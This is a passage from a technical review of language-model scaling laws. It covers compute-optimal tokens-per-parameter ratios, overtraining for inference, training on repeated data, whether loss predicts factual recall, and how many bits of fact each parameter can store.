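L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

and the experiments determine only the sum in brackets. Many pairs of A and B fit equally well, and each implies a different best split.

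Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, tested how much this matters by training about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. Another was a grid pairing each of ten model sizes with each of 12 amounts of text, from 10 million to 276 million tokens. They fitted four kinds of scaling law to each set and used them to predict the loss of models just outside the tested range. The laws fitted to the grid predicted better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons.

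On Wikipedia text, the fixed ratios implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, and the grid implied C^0.68. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be 12 times larger by the first estimate and 110 times larger by the second. The grid was unreliable here too, because its fit put the irreducible loss at zero, which is impossible for real text.

This problem has little effect on the 20-to-1 ratio. DeepMind's runs covered ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, a range wide enough to pass the test that Kricheli and colleagues derived. Of the 24 published designs they checked, 13 failed, so other scaling laws are more at risk. It is unclear how much the problem matters for larger models. When the researchers repeated the comparison with runs from ten public collections, designs that varied model size and the amount of text separately did better only about half the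 time.

### What missing the best ratio costs

The loss rises only gradually on either side of the best size, so these errors matter less. The table applies the corrected formula to different splits of Gopher's compute between model size and training tokens. The last column gives the share of that compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Compute needed with the best split |
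|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 billion | 0.66 trillion | 5 | 1.979 | 84% |
| 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1.974 | 100% |
| 36 billion | 2.7 trillion | 74 | 1.979 | 84% |
| 18 billion | 5.3 trillion | 294 | 1.994 | 52% |
| 7.2 billion | 13 trillion | 1,840 | 2.030 | 18% |

Halving the model from its best size raises the loss from limited parameters by 27%, while doubling the text lowers the loss from limited text by 22%. Both losses start at about 0.08, so the two changes nearly cancel. A developer whose ratio is four times too high or too low wastes about 16% of the compute. The waste grows quickly beyond that, and training a model a tenth of the best size wastes more than four fifths of the compute.

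### Better text

The best ratio also depends on the quality of the training text. Bi and colleagues (2024), cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that higher-quality text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. The formula suggests that when a model learns more from each token, a shortage of text does less harm, so it makes sense to move some compute into parameters. If better filtering made every token worth two of the old ones, the best model for Gopher's compute would grow from 72 billion to about 103 billion parameters, and the best ratio would fall from 18 to 9 tokens per parameter. This calculation keeps the formula's exponents fixed, though real improvements in text may change them too.

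Developers can use better text to make a model smaller instead. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a model with at most 16 billion active parameters performed as well as DeepSeek's earlier V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. It gives better selection of training text as one reason. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not show how much the text contributed.

### Ratios in released models

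Several recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were trained on far more than 20 tokens per active parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900. The figures for DeepSeek's two models come from the company's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
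|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |

V4-Pro is heavily overtrained relative to Chinchilla's ratio if only its active parameters are counted, but almost exactly at that ratio if all its parameters are counted. DeepMind's experiments used dense models, so they do not show which count to use for a mixture of experts.

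DeepSeek trained both models on nearly the same amount of text, although Pro has almost four times as many active parameters. If a developer uses one dataset for a whole family of models, the smallest have the highest ratios.

### Models that serve many queries

By the 6ND rule, training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than training Gopher did. Under the corrected formula, the optimal model for that much compute would have about 81 billion parameters, ten times as many as Llama 3 8B. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out when training a smaller model on more tokens saves compute overall.

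Running a model takes about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes. A developer who wants a certain loss, and expects the model to process I tokens over its lifetime, should therefore minimise

6ND + 2NI

while holding the loss fixed. At the minimum,

αA/N^α = (1 + I/(3D)) × βB/D^β

When I is zero, this condition gives the lowest training compute. As I grows, the weight on the right-hand side increases, which favours a smaller model trained on more text. The weight reaches 2 when the model processes three times as many tokens in use as it did in training.

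Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically with DeepMind's uncorrected constants. In one example, a developer wants a model as good as a compute-optimal one with 30 billion parameters and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text takes about 29% more compute, but running it takes 55% less, so total compute falls by 28%.

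The corrected constants give similar savings. The table shows the cheapest ways to match the predicted loss of the model with 72 billion parameters:

| Tokens processed in use | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Total compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1× | none |
| 10 trillion | 34 billion | 3.7 trillion | 109 | 1.3× | 29% |
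| 100 trillion | 21 billion | 13 trillion | 625 | 2.8× | 61% |

To check whether models keep improving at such ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss kept falling up to the highest ratios they tested, which were 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest size and at most 1,000 for the others. They found no sign of the minimum size suggested by earlier work, below which extra text stops helping. But a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimated how much extra text would help at extreme ones, so the saving in the last row of the table is probably too high. The developer also has to guess the demand before training starts.

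### Several answers per question

Some systems draw several answers to a question and pick one. A smaller model can draw more answers for the same compute, which strengthens the case for overtraining. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, looked for the model size N, training tokens D and number of attempts k that give the best results when

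6ND ≤ the training budget

2Nk ≤ the budget for running the model, per token

A question counts as solved if at least one of the k attempts is right. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, it solves the question with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 5% of the time therefore solves the question 64% of the time with 20 attempts.

The researchers used 85 models from Porian and colleagues' experiments and trained 21 more at high ratios. All had between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They predicted results in two ways, by adding a term for k to DeepMind's loss formula and by modelling how the chance of a right answer varies between questions. Both methods favoured much smaller models trained on much more text. These are some of the measured results at the largest training budget, with the size of the winning model in brackets:

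| Task | Best overtrained model | Best model by standard scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple factual recall | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.2% (611 million) |

The model with 37 million parameters trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. Under the running budget, it gets 27 attempts at each question, while the model with 901 million parameters gets one. Much of the smaller model's advantage comes from those extra attempts. Allowing them is reasonable for programming, where tests can identify an answer that works, but it is a poor fit for factual recall, because someone who needs a date gains little from a dozen guesses without a way to tell which is right.

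Overtrained models still did better after further training on three of the tasks, though the best ratios were somewhat lower. Roberts and colleagues extend their predictions to 10²⁵ operations, about 400,000 times their largest training budget. The effect plausibly has the same direction at that scale, but experiments with models this small provide little evidence about the exact ratio.

### When text runs out

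All of this assumes that developers can find more text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2026 training datasets would become as large as the whole stock of public human-written text. A developer who has used all the available text can spend extra compute only on repeating it or on adding parameters.

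Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition is worth. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes through the data. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful is

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))

Four passes through a dataset help as much as one pass through 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. Yan et al., in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, found that the number of passes that help almost as much as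 new text depends on the dataset's size and makeup, so it is not always four.

Muennighoff and colleagues recommend putting somewhat more of the extra compute into passes than into parameters. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, a model reached a lower loss when it was 27% smaller than DeepMind's law suggests. But the best models were still very large for the amount of unique text. With 100 million unique tokens, the best size for a single pass is about 7 million parameters, and the lowest loss came from models 20 to 60 times larger, trained for many more passes. Those models had between one and four parameters for every unique token, whereas the 20-to-1 ratio gives one parameter for every 20 tokens.

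Their formula cannot describe overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Developers can limit this with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, with well-chosen weight decay, the loss on a dataset of 200 million tokens kept falling as models grew, up to 140 times Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to tokens.

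Baron and colleagues built this into a scaling law. They also allowed for ensembles, groups of M separately trained models whose predictions are averaged:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ(N/U^γ)^κ − F(1 − 1/M)^μ/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ)

The fourth term is a penalty for overfitting, which grows with repetition and model size and shrinks with more unique text. The last term is the gain from the ensemble, which is zero for a single model. An earlier law without this term implied that using more than about 10¹⁹ operations to train on 100 million tokens makes the loss worse. Baron and colleagues traced much of that problem to using the same weight decay at every scale. The best weight decay rises with both model size and the number of passes.

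The earlier recipe reached a loss of 3.35 at best on 100 million tokens. The new one reached 3.27 with 10¹⁹ operations and just under 3.20 with 10²⁰, which is about 12 times the compute of the runs used to fit the law. At the higher budgets, the recommended size of each model and the number of passes level off, and most of the extra compute goes into more ensemble members. Every member runs on every query, so the ensemble loses the low compute per query that makes small, overtrained models attractive.

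Several of the same researchers, at the company Q Labs, extrapolated the law to 5 trillion unique tokens and 10²⁹ operations in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026). The 20-to-1 ratio gives 250 billion parameters for that many tokens, and the law gave about 7,000 times as many, counted over the whole ensemble. The law comes from models with 30 million to 398 million parameters, trained on datasets of 25 million to 400 million tokens. The projection uses 12,500 times as much data as the largest of these datasets and a billion times as much compute as the largest test. The experiments support using more parameters per unique token as compute outgrows the supply of text, but they are far too small to support a figure like 7,000.

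## The view that factual recall follows general capability

Facts are part of the text that a language model learns to predict. If a model learns to give "Capra" a higher probability after "The director of *It Happened One Night* was Frank", its loss on that sentence falls and it becomes more likely to answer a quiz question about the film correctly. On this view, recall does not need a separate scaling law. The split of compute between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss should also give the best recall, or close to it.

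If a model's total loss on the tokens of the right answer, given the question, is ℓ, then the model gives that answer a probability of exactly e^(−ℓ). But scaling laws predict average loss, and Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that this is not the loss on any particular answer.

### What Chinchilla and Gopher could recall

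The clearest early evidence comes from Chinchilla and Gopher, which used similar amounts of training compute but split it very differently. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both models on closed-book questions, with varying numbers of worked examples, and listed GPT-3's scores where they had them:

| Test | Worked examples | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
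| Natural Questions | 0 | 16.6% | 10.1% | 14.6% |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 31.5% | 24.5% | – |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 35.5% | 28.2% | 29.9% |
| TriviaQA, unfiltered | 0 | 67.0% | 52.8% | 64.3% |
| TriviaQA, unfiltered | 5 | 73.2% | 63.6% | – |
| TriviaQA, unfiltered | 64 | 72.3% | 61.3% | 71.2% |

These results show that parameter count alone does not determine how much a model can recall. GPT-3 is further evidence of this, since it scored higher than Gopher on every test they share, with fewer parameters and the same number of training tokens, though its training text was different.

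The results do not show that the best split for loss is also the best split for recall, because Gopher was trained on so little text for its size that more text would have improved almost any ability. If the best size for recall at this compute were 120 billion parameters, well above the 72 billion that minimises loss, Chinchilla would still be closer to that size than Gopher is.

Chinchilla's training used a newer optimiser than Gopher's, kept a more precise copy of the parameters and used a different mix of text. Wikipedia made up 1% of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 14 billion, and 2% of Gopher's 300 billion, or 6 billion. Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, which implies about 1.5 times for Gopher's. Since the answers in Natural Questions come from Wikipedia, this result could also support the view that recall is limited by how often facts are repeated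 in training.

Both tests also favour well-known facts, because one consists of real Google searches and the other of questions from quiz websites. They are weak evidence of how the two models would compare on facts that appear in only a few documents.

### Predicting benchmark scores from loss

Developers often assume that loss determines test scores when they plan a large training run. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They found that the average error on a group of tests follows

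Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where L is the loss on a standard set of web text, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the results. Neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens appears in the formula, so two models with the same loss should have the same average error however they reached it.

The researchers used smaller models to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tests, and came within 0.05% of the true value. Their prediction for a heavily overtrained model, with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, was within 3.6%. The first figure was partly luck, since it rose to 10.6% when they left one model out of the fit.

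Predictions for single tests were much worse. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short passage, they were off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. Errors on different tests can cancel out in an average, so an accurate prediction of the average does not show that every ability follows the loss. Only one of the 17 tests, a set of questions based on the Wikidata database, clearly tests factual recall.

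*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the benchmark scores of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in two steps. The team first related training compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, using small models trained with at most 10²² operations. It then related that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, adding results from the older Llama 2 models. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, was only slightly too low, although the 405-billion-parameter model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small models.

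This success gives the view only limited support. The method starts from the loss on the answers themselves, so it could work even if that loss fell at a different rate from the loss on general text. The first step also used only compute-optimal models, so its results cannot show how scores change with the split between parameters and tokens.

### Models with equal loss

A better test compares models that reached the same loss with different numbers of parameters and tokens. Du and colleagues did this with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens from the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. A small model needs more text than a large one to reach a given loss, so models at equal loss differed in both parameters and training tokens.

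On closed-book TriviaQA, all three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score. It was −0.984 on a Chinese test of factual recall. The correlation was weaker, at −0.80, on MMLU, a test of general ability, because scores stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

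The researchers then trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Each model's learning-rate schedule matched its amount of training text, so none was judged partway through a run. These models largely fell on shared curves too.

This is the best evidence for the view, because it tests recall directly and varies both parameters and tokens. But the correlations are less decisive than they sound, because loss and recall both improve during training and would correlate strongly even if the curves for different sizes were slightly apart. The view depends on the curves overlapping, and the researchers judged this from charts, where a gap of a point or two would be easy to miss. A single TriviaQA score could also hide a difference between sizes on the rarest facts.

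The one exception was in results that Du and colleagues took from Meta's original LLaMA models. During the first tenth of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed its curves in a way that distorted the early points. The same pattern would appear if a large model trained on little text recalled fewer facts than its loss implied.

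More recent work supports the general principle but doesn't settle whether it applies to factual recall. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) used over 6,000 saved versions of models to study how loss on one body of text relates to loss on another. The choice of training text had the largest effect on this relationship, and model size had little or none. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the broader idea that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities, and their own experiments assume it.

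*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that scores on a particular task usually follow no predictable scaling law. Lourie and colleagues cite a figure of 39% for the share of tasks that scale reliably. This is compatible with a correspondence between loss and scores, because two models with equal loss could have equal scores even if nobody could have predicted those scores from smaller models.

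A result in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) is harder to reconcile with this view. The paper compares two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 layers half as wide, which gives them roughly equal numbers of parameters. The wide model had a clearly lower loss but did slightly worse on the tests. So loss does not exactly determine scores, even for models trained on the same text, though these two models differed in shape rather than size.

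Small departures are also hard to detect. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that accuracy on a single task varies considerably between saved versions of a model, especially a small model. Researchers therefore often average over tasks or measure how well the model predicts the text of the answers.

### Many small items behind a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for why a model's loss falls smoothly even if it learns facts separately. They suppose that a model's abilities consist of quanta, indivisible items that it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. One quantum might retrieve a fact and another might continue a numbered list.

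Suppose the k-th most useful item helps to predict a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). A model that has learned the first n items does badly on the tokens that depend on the rest. Adding up the shares of all the items after n gives

extra loss ∝ n^−α

which is a power law. If every item takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/c items, so the extra loss falls as N^−α. If a model must also meet an item τ times to learn it, the rarest item it can learn is the one that appears about τ times in D tokens. That makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the extra loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

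The theory therefore predicts the exponent for text in DeepMind's formula from α, the exponent for parameters. With the corrected α of 0.348, the exponent for text should be 0.348/1.348, or 0.26, but the measured value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The error also affects the best split of compute, C, between model size and text. If a developer chooses N and D so that the model runs out of space and text at the same time, the theory predicts that the best model size grows as C^(1/(α+2)), or C^0.43, while the corrected fit gives C^0.51.

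Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism works in an artificial task. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles, each of which required determining whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. Some puzzles appeared far more often than others, following a power law. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

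Their evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at a particular model size, but the loss on most tokens fell gradually over several sizes. The researchers attribute the gradual improvement to tokens that depend on many items at once. They also grouped tokens that seemed to use the same parts of a small model, and found that the group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. They estimate the uncertainty in the measured slope to be at least 0.2. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

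Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They recorded the loss on individual tokens in their contexts across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed high for a while, fell over a fairly short period and then levelled off. For a given token, the loss fell at about the same point in runs with different random seeds.

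The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took its midpoint as the time the model learned that token. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later. From this distribution of learning times and one standard shape for the drop in each token's loss, the researchers could closely reconstruct how fast the average loss fell. This worked whether they varied training steps, the amount of text or model size. Using the learning times to choose training text also made the loss fall 11% faster.

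This is good evidence that a smooth loss curve can consist of many separate steps, but it does not show that each step is the learning of a fact. Tokens from knowledge-heavy text were learned later than those from ordinary web text and earlier than those from code and explicit reasoning. Rare tokens were learned later than common ones, but this does not show that rare facts were too, because a rare fact can end in a common word.

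Theories without quanta also predict smooth power laws, so a power law alone is not evidence for quanta. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how loss falls with more training text without assuming any separate items. In their account, more text lets a model use words further back. They measured how quickly a longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with distance. From these two measurements, they correctly predicted the exponent for small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

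### How rare facts can lag behind

In the quanta account, one number, n, determines both a model's loss and which facts it knows. The model learns common facts and skills early and rare ones late. Performance on a benchmark with many items of varying frequency should therefore improve steadily as the loss falls, which Du and colleagues found for TriviaQA.

The same account allows knowledge of rare facts to lag well behind general capability. If α is 0.35 and each token depends on a single item, a model that goes from knowing the most useful million items to knowing the most useful ten million improves on only about 0.4% of tokens. Its average loss hardly changes, even though some of the nine million new items may be facts that people ask about. Because of the threshold τ, learning a fact that is ten times rarer also takes ten times as much text if the mix of text stays the same.

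Recall of rare facts can be far below recall of common ones even if both depend only on the loss. Slow progress on obscure questions therefore does not refute this view. Refuting it would require two models trained on the same text that have the same loss but recall different numbers of facts.

The theory rules that out only because it assumes every item needs the same number of parameters, c, and exposures, τ, which is doubtful. A grammatical rule covers a huge number of sentences, whereas a birth date has to be stored separately for each person. If facts need more parameters or fewer exposures than skills do, the best split of compute for facts would differ from the best split for skills.

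## The view that parameters limit factual knowledge

A language model can apply a rule to determine whether a large number is even, but no rule gives a particular person's date of birth, so the model must store the date in its parameters to answer correctly. On this view, a model's size limits how many such facts it can store, and training on more text cannot raise that limit.

A counting argument shows that some limit must exist. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. Suppose its training text states F independent facts, each with V equally likely values, so that the text could have had V^F different versions. If training on two versions produced the same setting, the model would give the same answers after both, and some answers would be wrong for at least one version. To be right whatever the facts are, the model needs

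b × P ≥ F × log₂ V

No architecture or training method can make a model store more information than its parameters can hold. But that limit is high, since 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each could in principle hold 112 billion bits. The practical question is how much of that capacity training fills with facts.

### Measuring what a model has stored

Nobody knows exactly how many bits of fact real text contains, or how many of them a model could have guessed. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by using invented people. A program drew each person's name from 160 million possibilities and chose their attributes at random. It then wrote biographies, choosing among 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the sentences, so a model was almost never trained on the same biography twice. The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, using a slightly updated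 version of OpenAI's GPT-2 architecture, on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people.

The researchers added up the loss only on names and attribute values, leaving out stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance". If an attribute has V equally likely values and the model gives the right one a probability of p, its parameters must on average hold at least

log₂(p × V) bits

about that attribute. For a birth date, a model that is certain of the right answer has stored all 16 bits. A model that gives it a probability of one half has stored 15 bits, and one that spreads its bets evenly has stored none.

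Names count too, because the model has to learn which of the 160 million possible people exist. The number of bits per parameter is then

F × (log₂ 160,000,000 − ℓ_name + 47.6 − ℓ_values) / P

where F is now the number of people, 47.6 is the number of bits in one person's attributes (including one bit for the pronoun), and ℓ_name and ℓ_values are the model's losses per person, converted to bits. A model that had learned a million people perfectly would have stored about 55 million bits.

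This is a lower bound because the parameters also store things it doesn't count, such as the sentence templates. It applies on average over randomly generated facts. No such bound exists for one fixed set of facts, because a designer could build the answers into the architecture.

### Two bits per parameter

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models of every size had stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none had stored more than 2.3. When the facts amounted to less than 1.8 bits per parameter, models learned nearly all of them. This pattern would be expected from a storage limit, since recall should be almost perfect until the space runs out.

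The result held across the architectures and datasets tested. Deep, narrow models stored about as much as shallow, wide ones, as did models with the LLaMA and Mistral architectures and even models without feed-forward layers, where many researchers had thought facts were stored. Allen-Zhu and Li also replaced the biographies with made-up ID codes, varying the number of attributes from 1 to 50 and the number of possible values from 10 to 10,000. The best models still stored at least 2 bits per parameter.

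With 100 exposures, the best models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. LLaMA and Mistral models did up to 1.3 times worse than GPT-2 models, a gap the researchers traced to a type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train. The same parameters could hold twice as much after more training, so the figure for 100 exposures is not a limit on how much they can store.

### Lower precision and unused experts

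Developers often compress a trained model by rounding its parameters to fewer bits. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded theirs from 16 bits to 8, the models lost almost nothing. They then stored 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, a quarter of the theoretical maximum of 8. Rounding to 4 bits cut this to 0.7 bits per parameter, a loss of about two thirds of the facts. The researchers tested one compression method, applied after training, and suggest that training models for low precision might do better.

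They also tested mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts per layer, in which each token used one expert and about 9% of all parameters. After 1,000 exposures, these models stored only 1.3 times less per total parameter than a dense model, or about 17 bits per active parameter. After 100 exposures, they stored 1.5 times less per total parameter. Storage therefore depends far more on the total parameter count than on the active count.

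### Junk text

Most web pages contain few facts worth learning. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training tokens junk. In most tests, the junk was biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, so each person appeared in training a few times at most. The table compares how much of the useful facts models stored when trained with junk and after 100 exposures without it.

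| Junk text | Exposures to each useful fact | Storage compared with no junk and 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 1/20 |
| 100 million people | 300 | 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 600 | 2/3 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 3/4 |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | the same |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 100 | 1/2 |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 300 | the same |

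The models learned almost nothing about the 100 million people in the junk data, so the junk did not fill them up. It slowed the learning of useful facts, and more exposures made up much of the loss. But even after 1,000 exposures, models trained with junk stored less than half of the 2 bits per parameter stored by models trained without it.

The marker was a special token at the start of each useful passage. The models learned the marked text much faster, even though nothing in their training explained the token. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest starting every training document with the name of its source website, such as wikipedia.org. The size of the benefit on real pages is uncertain, because web text does not divide as neatly into useful and random facts.

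### Separating memorisation from generalisation

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) began with the problem that a model may produce a training passage either because it memorised the passage or because it can work out what comes next. For example, a model that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have seen the answer or calculated it.

Their solution uses compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a program needs to encode that text with the model's help. A text to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The researchers compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of how such text works:

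memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

With both available, the program uses whichever gives the text a higher probability. Anything the reference model can already predict counts as generalisation.

To measure total capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added strings, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 strings.

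Across models with up to 20 million parameters, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. In a comparison of precisions, capacity averaged 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the memory per parameter increased capacity by only 9%.

The researchers then trained models on real web text from the FineWeb dataset, using a larger model trained on much more of it as their reference. At first, small models memorised more as the dataset grew. Once the dataset held more information than they could store, they memorised less and got better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without space for more individual passages has to use patterns that many passages share. With enough training text, the models could complete passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen.

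### Why the estimates differ

Two studies from 2026 give further figures. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted Morris and colleagues' method to random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* looked for the smallest model that could recall all of a set of random triples.

| What the model had to store | Maximum exposures | Bits per parameter |
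|---|---|---|
| Facts in invented biographies | 1,000 | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Random strings | tens of thousands or more | about 3.6 |
| Random labels | 5,000 | 0.785 |
| Random triples, all recalled correctly | 40,000 | 2.04 to 2.19 |

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter are both correct for what they measure, but 2 is the better guide for questions about facts. With random strings, every token counts towards the total, and the model only has to continue a string from its beginning. With biographies, the model also has to learn English sentences, which don't count towards the total, and connect a name to a birth date whatever the order and wording. Training length also differed. Morris and colleagues ran a million steps with 2,048 strings in each, so the 36,000 strings that fill their 6.9-million-parameter model would each appear more than 50,000 times. Nobody has yet established how much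 each difference contributes to the gap between the figures.

The estimate of 0.785 comes from training that discouraged memorisation. Song and Ye switched off a random fifth of the signals in the feed-forward layers and applied very strong weight decay. Their models had 5,600 to 21,000 parameters and were trained on sequences of four random tokens followed by a random label, with only the label counted towards the estimate. The researchers needed a reference point for a study of when small models start to generalise, and they say the number is what these models achieved, not an upper limit for the architecture. Training choices can therefore push storage well below what the parameters could hold.

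#### A result that seemed to break the limit

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* appears at first to contradict all of this. As the number of facts F rose from 45 to 49,920, the smallest width d that a one-layer model needed for perfect recall grew only with the logarithm of F:

d = 2.756 × ln(F + 80.6) − 10.09

By this formula, capacity grows exponentially with width, so a slightly wider model could hold many more facts. The paper concludes that language models may be able to store far more than earlier studies suggested.

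That conclusion depends on which parameters one counts. Every entity in this experiment had its own token, and so its own row in the embedding table. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the model needed a width of 19, which gave it 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 in it. The facts contained 49,920 × log₂ 16,640 ≈ 700,000 bits, or 152 bits per parameter without the table and 2.18 with it. The paper reports that, counting every parameter, storage levelled off between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law was wrong partly because it also left out embedding parameters.

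The figure of roughly 2 bits per parameter for independent facts also seems to hold when most parameters are outside the embedding table. The table held 99% of this model's parameters, but in another of the paper's experiments, with 9,216 facts about only 96 entities, the model needed a width of 45, which put about three quarters of its parameters outside the table. The result works out to about 1.8 bits per parameter.

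The models needed careful training to achieve this. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew much faster with the number of facts. With full tuning, facts that followed from others took less space, as the counting argument predicts. For example, if every sibling relation holds in both directions, a model needs to store only half of them.

#### An estimate for Wikidata

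Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, asked how large a model would need to be to memorise Wikidata, a public database of facts. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, they trained models directly on triples, found that the number of facts stored grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and estimated that the model would need about 1 trillion parameters.

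This estimate is probably too high. Their scaling runs made 50 to 200 passes through the facts, but in their tests recall kept improving up to about 1,000 passes. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, increasing exposures from 100 to 1,000 doubled the amount stored. A similar gain would lower the estimate to around 500 billion parameters, still more than most models have.

### Reusing the same parameters

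If parameters limit storage, more computation without more parameters should not help a model hold more facts. Looped models allow a direct test because they pass each token through the same layers several times before predicting the next one. Four loops take about four times the computation of one.

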